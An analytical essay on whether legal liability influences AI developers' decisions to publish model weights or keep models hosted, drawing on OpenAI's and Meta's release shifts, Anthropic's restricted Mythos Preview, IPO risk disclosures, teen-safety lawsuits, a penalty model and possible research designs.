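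In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It said it wanted to help smaller organizations and poorer countries that can't easily use hosted models, and to spread AI built in the United States. Competition had already changed its thinking. In January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He later delayed the release for more safety tests, noting that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

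Meta has moved the other way, from open models toward closed ones. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models partly on the grounds that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models and didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed one. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026, the company released Muse Spark without publishing the weights, though it hoped to open later versions. By then it was also spending heavily on AI, which gave it more reason to charge for its models.

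### Anthropic's restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organizations could use it to find and fix flaws through a program called Project Glasswing, but they did not receive the model's weights, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it wanted defenders to have a head start over attackers.

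There is good evidence that both the danger and the benefit were real. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multistep network intrusion in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Before the model's public release, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

Landolt and colleagues model this kind of decision as a game. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. If both sides get a better model at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, but releasing it to defenders first gives them an advantage in ability that lets them catch up. The developer chooses how long to wait by weighing the defenders' gain against the drawbacks of delaying the public release. Early access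 for defenders was the best option across the range of abilities studied, but the estimates came from a panel of language models.

The game has no courts or damages, so it shows that a developer could sensibly restrict a model for reasons other than liability. But it assumes that the developer cares how defenders fare, and the prospect of paying damages for attacks could be one reason to care. A host that feared lawsuits would also have restricted Mythos Preview, as would a company short of computing power. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors it underestimated how much computing power it would need.

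Anthropic's general position on open weights doesn't mention liability either. Axios reports that in July 2026, dozens of companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, asked the US government in a joint letter to leave open models unrestricted. The debut of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, which Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He said powerful open models may carry more risk because developers can't easily add guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the weights. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

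If a company publishes a model's weights and doesn't mention liability, its silence is only weak evidence that liability played no part in the decision. A developer that admitted publishing a model to avoid lawsuits would give plaintiffs excellent evidence against it. Silence is slightly stronger evidence when a company restricts a model, because admitting to a fear of lawsuits would then do less damage in court.

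### Where lawsuits have probably mattered

The clearest responses to lawsuits concern teenagers. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August 2025, and about a week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. In October, five months after the *Garcia* ruling, Character.AI said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

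The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to these changes, although the publicity and the regulators might have prompted them anyway. Both companies kept hosting their models and tried to make them safer, as liability is supposed to encourage. Neither responded by publishing weights and letting someone else run the chatbot, which would have meant giving up its main product.

### What companies tell investors

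Companies must describe the risks to their business when they sell shares to the public. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages out of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

Anthropic regards liability as a serious risk. It warns that the harm from a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The company doubts its current policies would be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It has also made some uncapped promises to cover other parties' legal losses (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI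 disaster could be too big*).

Anthropic warned that the liability limits in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" if an AI agent causes harm, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reported in September, citing Reuters. The company also said it was unclear whether the law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else.

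These risks make hosting more expensive, but Anthropic doesn't present publishing weights as a way to avoid them. It says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if evaluations or monitoring show that a model needs more testing. Doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). SpaceX's warnings about lawsuits over Grok's images concern a feature it had already released.

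Risk disclosures are a poor guide to a company's motives. Lawyers include every plausible danger, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions, but companies also want to reassure buyers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing understates both the danger of its technology and how much it would sacrifice for safety.

The largest payments so far have little to do with how companies release their models. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Sellers reports that its insurance didn't cover the full amount. In October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle suits that insurers wouldn't fully cover, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which cites the *Financial Times*. Copyright suits over training material arise from how a company built its model, so it can't avoid them by publishing the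 weights. These suits may give developers a reason to keep their training data secret even when they publish weights, but competition also gives them a reason to do so.

### Explanations that compete with liability

Revenue is the simplest explanation for keeping models closed. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so the copyright settlement equals about eight days of revenue at that rate. Publishing its best model would put much of that income at risk, so Anthropic would probably keep hosting under almost any liability rule.

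Critics quoted by The Next Web think Anthropic declined to sign the July letter because open models compete with its business. That is plausible, but Amodei also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models, even though he acknowledged a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Companies that signed also had interests of their own. Nvidia, for example, would favor free models even if there were no liability, because they complement its chips.

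OpenAI's position shows how hard it is to infer a company's motive from its public stance. Days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. OpenAI then signed the letter, but a company can consistently worry about the strongest open models and oppose restrictions on open models as a whole.

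National policy can change a release decision faster than a lawsuit can. In June 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Fortune (2026) presents this as a sign that the government was willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. A damages claim filed the same day would probably have taken years to resolve.

Liability has therefore had little, if any, effect so far on whether companies publish model weights or host the models themselves. It is probably part of why companies added protections for teenagers as quickly as they did. It might also have reinforced decisions that companies made mainly for other reasons, such as restricting Mythos Preview, but there is no way to tell how much.

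### How large would a legal cost have to be?

Qiu and colleagues' model of openness rules helps explain why legal costs may have had so little effect. A developer that keeps its model closed earns a share of the revenue when another company adapts the model. If a rule penalizes closed models, the developer opens its model just enough to comply when

**p > θ × [(δ − ε − c) × a₁ + a₀]**

Here *p* is the penalty and *θ* is the openness the rule requires, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is *δ*, its reputational gain from openness is *ε*, and the cost of running the model is *c*. The model's performance is *a*₀ before the other company adapts it and *a*₁ afterwards. Revenue equals final performance, and better models cost more to document and release openly.

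Suppose *δ* is 0.5, *ε* is 0.15, *c* is 0.01 and the rule requires openness of 0.2. If adapting the model doesn't change its performance, the penalty must exceed about 27% of revenue for the developer to comply. That is $27 million for a model that brings in $100 million and $134 million for one that brings in $500 million. With a flat penalty of $50 million, the developer would open the weaker model and keep the stronger one closed.

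A badly chosen rule can make both companies worse off without making the model more open, because the developer pays the penalty and changes nothing. If the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the developer may not release the model at all. For weak models, a well-chosen rule can make both companies better off, because the second company improves the model enough to raise their joint revenue.

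Unlike this penalty, expected damages from liability grow with the harm a model can do, so they may rise along with the revenue from a stronger model. They also depend on what victims can prove, and a developer can't escape them by reaching a set level of openness. The game leaves out harm to outsiders. It also has only one developer of general-purpose models, so it can't show how OpenAI might respond to DeepSeek or Kimi. Qiu and colleagues add that companies may aim for a legal threshold even when the penalty is minimal, and may also do so because they expect competitors to meet it.

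### Could researchers isolate the effect of liability?

A researcher could use difference-in-differences, as in the study of medical implants, to compare developers strongly affected by a legal change with those barely affected. Four legal changes might allow such a comparison.

| Legal change | Date | Possible comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* ruling | May 2025 | Consumer chatbot companies and those selling mainly to businesses | One trial court's early ruling, which other courts needn't follow |
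| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue | Requires disclosure, with only an indirect effect on damages |
| EU Product Liability Directive | December 9, 2026 | Commercial developers and exempt noncommercial ones | Developers have known the date since 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large developers and small ones | Covers mostly the same companies as SB 53 |

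A simple before-and-after comparison around the *Garcia* ruling can mislead. The timing of OpenAI's open-weight release doesn't show that the company was moving away from hosting in response to liability. OpenAI, which runs the best-known consumer chatbot, published the weights less than three months after the court treated a chatbot app as a product, but it had announced its plan to do so in March, before the ruling, and it kept ChatGPT running.

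The EU directive offers the best test because it changes who pays damages and exempts some open-source releases, though the first useful data won't come until 2027. If developers respond to it, commercial ones might rush to release models before December 9, and universities or nonprofits might publish more of the models that companies helped build. Comparing member states that adopt the rules late with those that adopt them on time won't reveal much, because anyone in Europe can download weights as soon as a developer publishes them.

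There are also very few developers to compare. With five in each group, one company changing its decision shifts the share of its group that publishes weights by 20 percentage points. The market also changes quickly. A surprise like Kimi K3 can alter several companies' plans at once, and the most exposed companies may react differently from the rest. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying smaller, more frequent choices, such as how long companies keep logs or which customers they accept.

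Internal records could show what a company's leaders considered, but legal advice is usually confidential. The judge's ruling on Meta's research into teenagers shows that a court can sometimes open such records. The suits against OpenAI might reveal how it weighed liability when it launched GPT-4o. But that was a hosted release, so the records may contain little about why the company later published weights.
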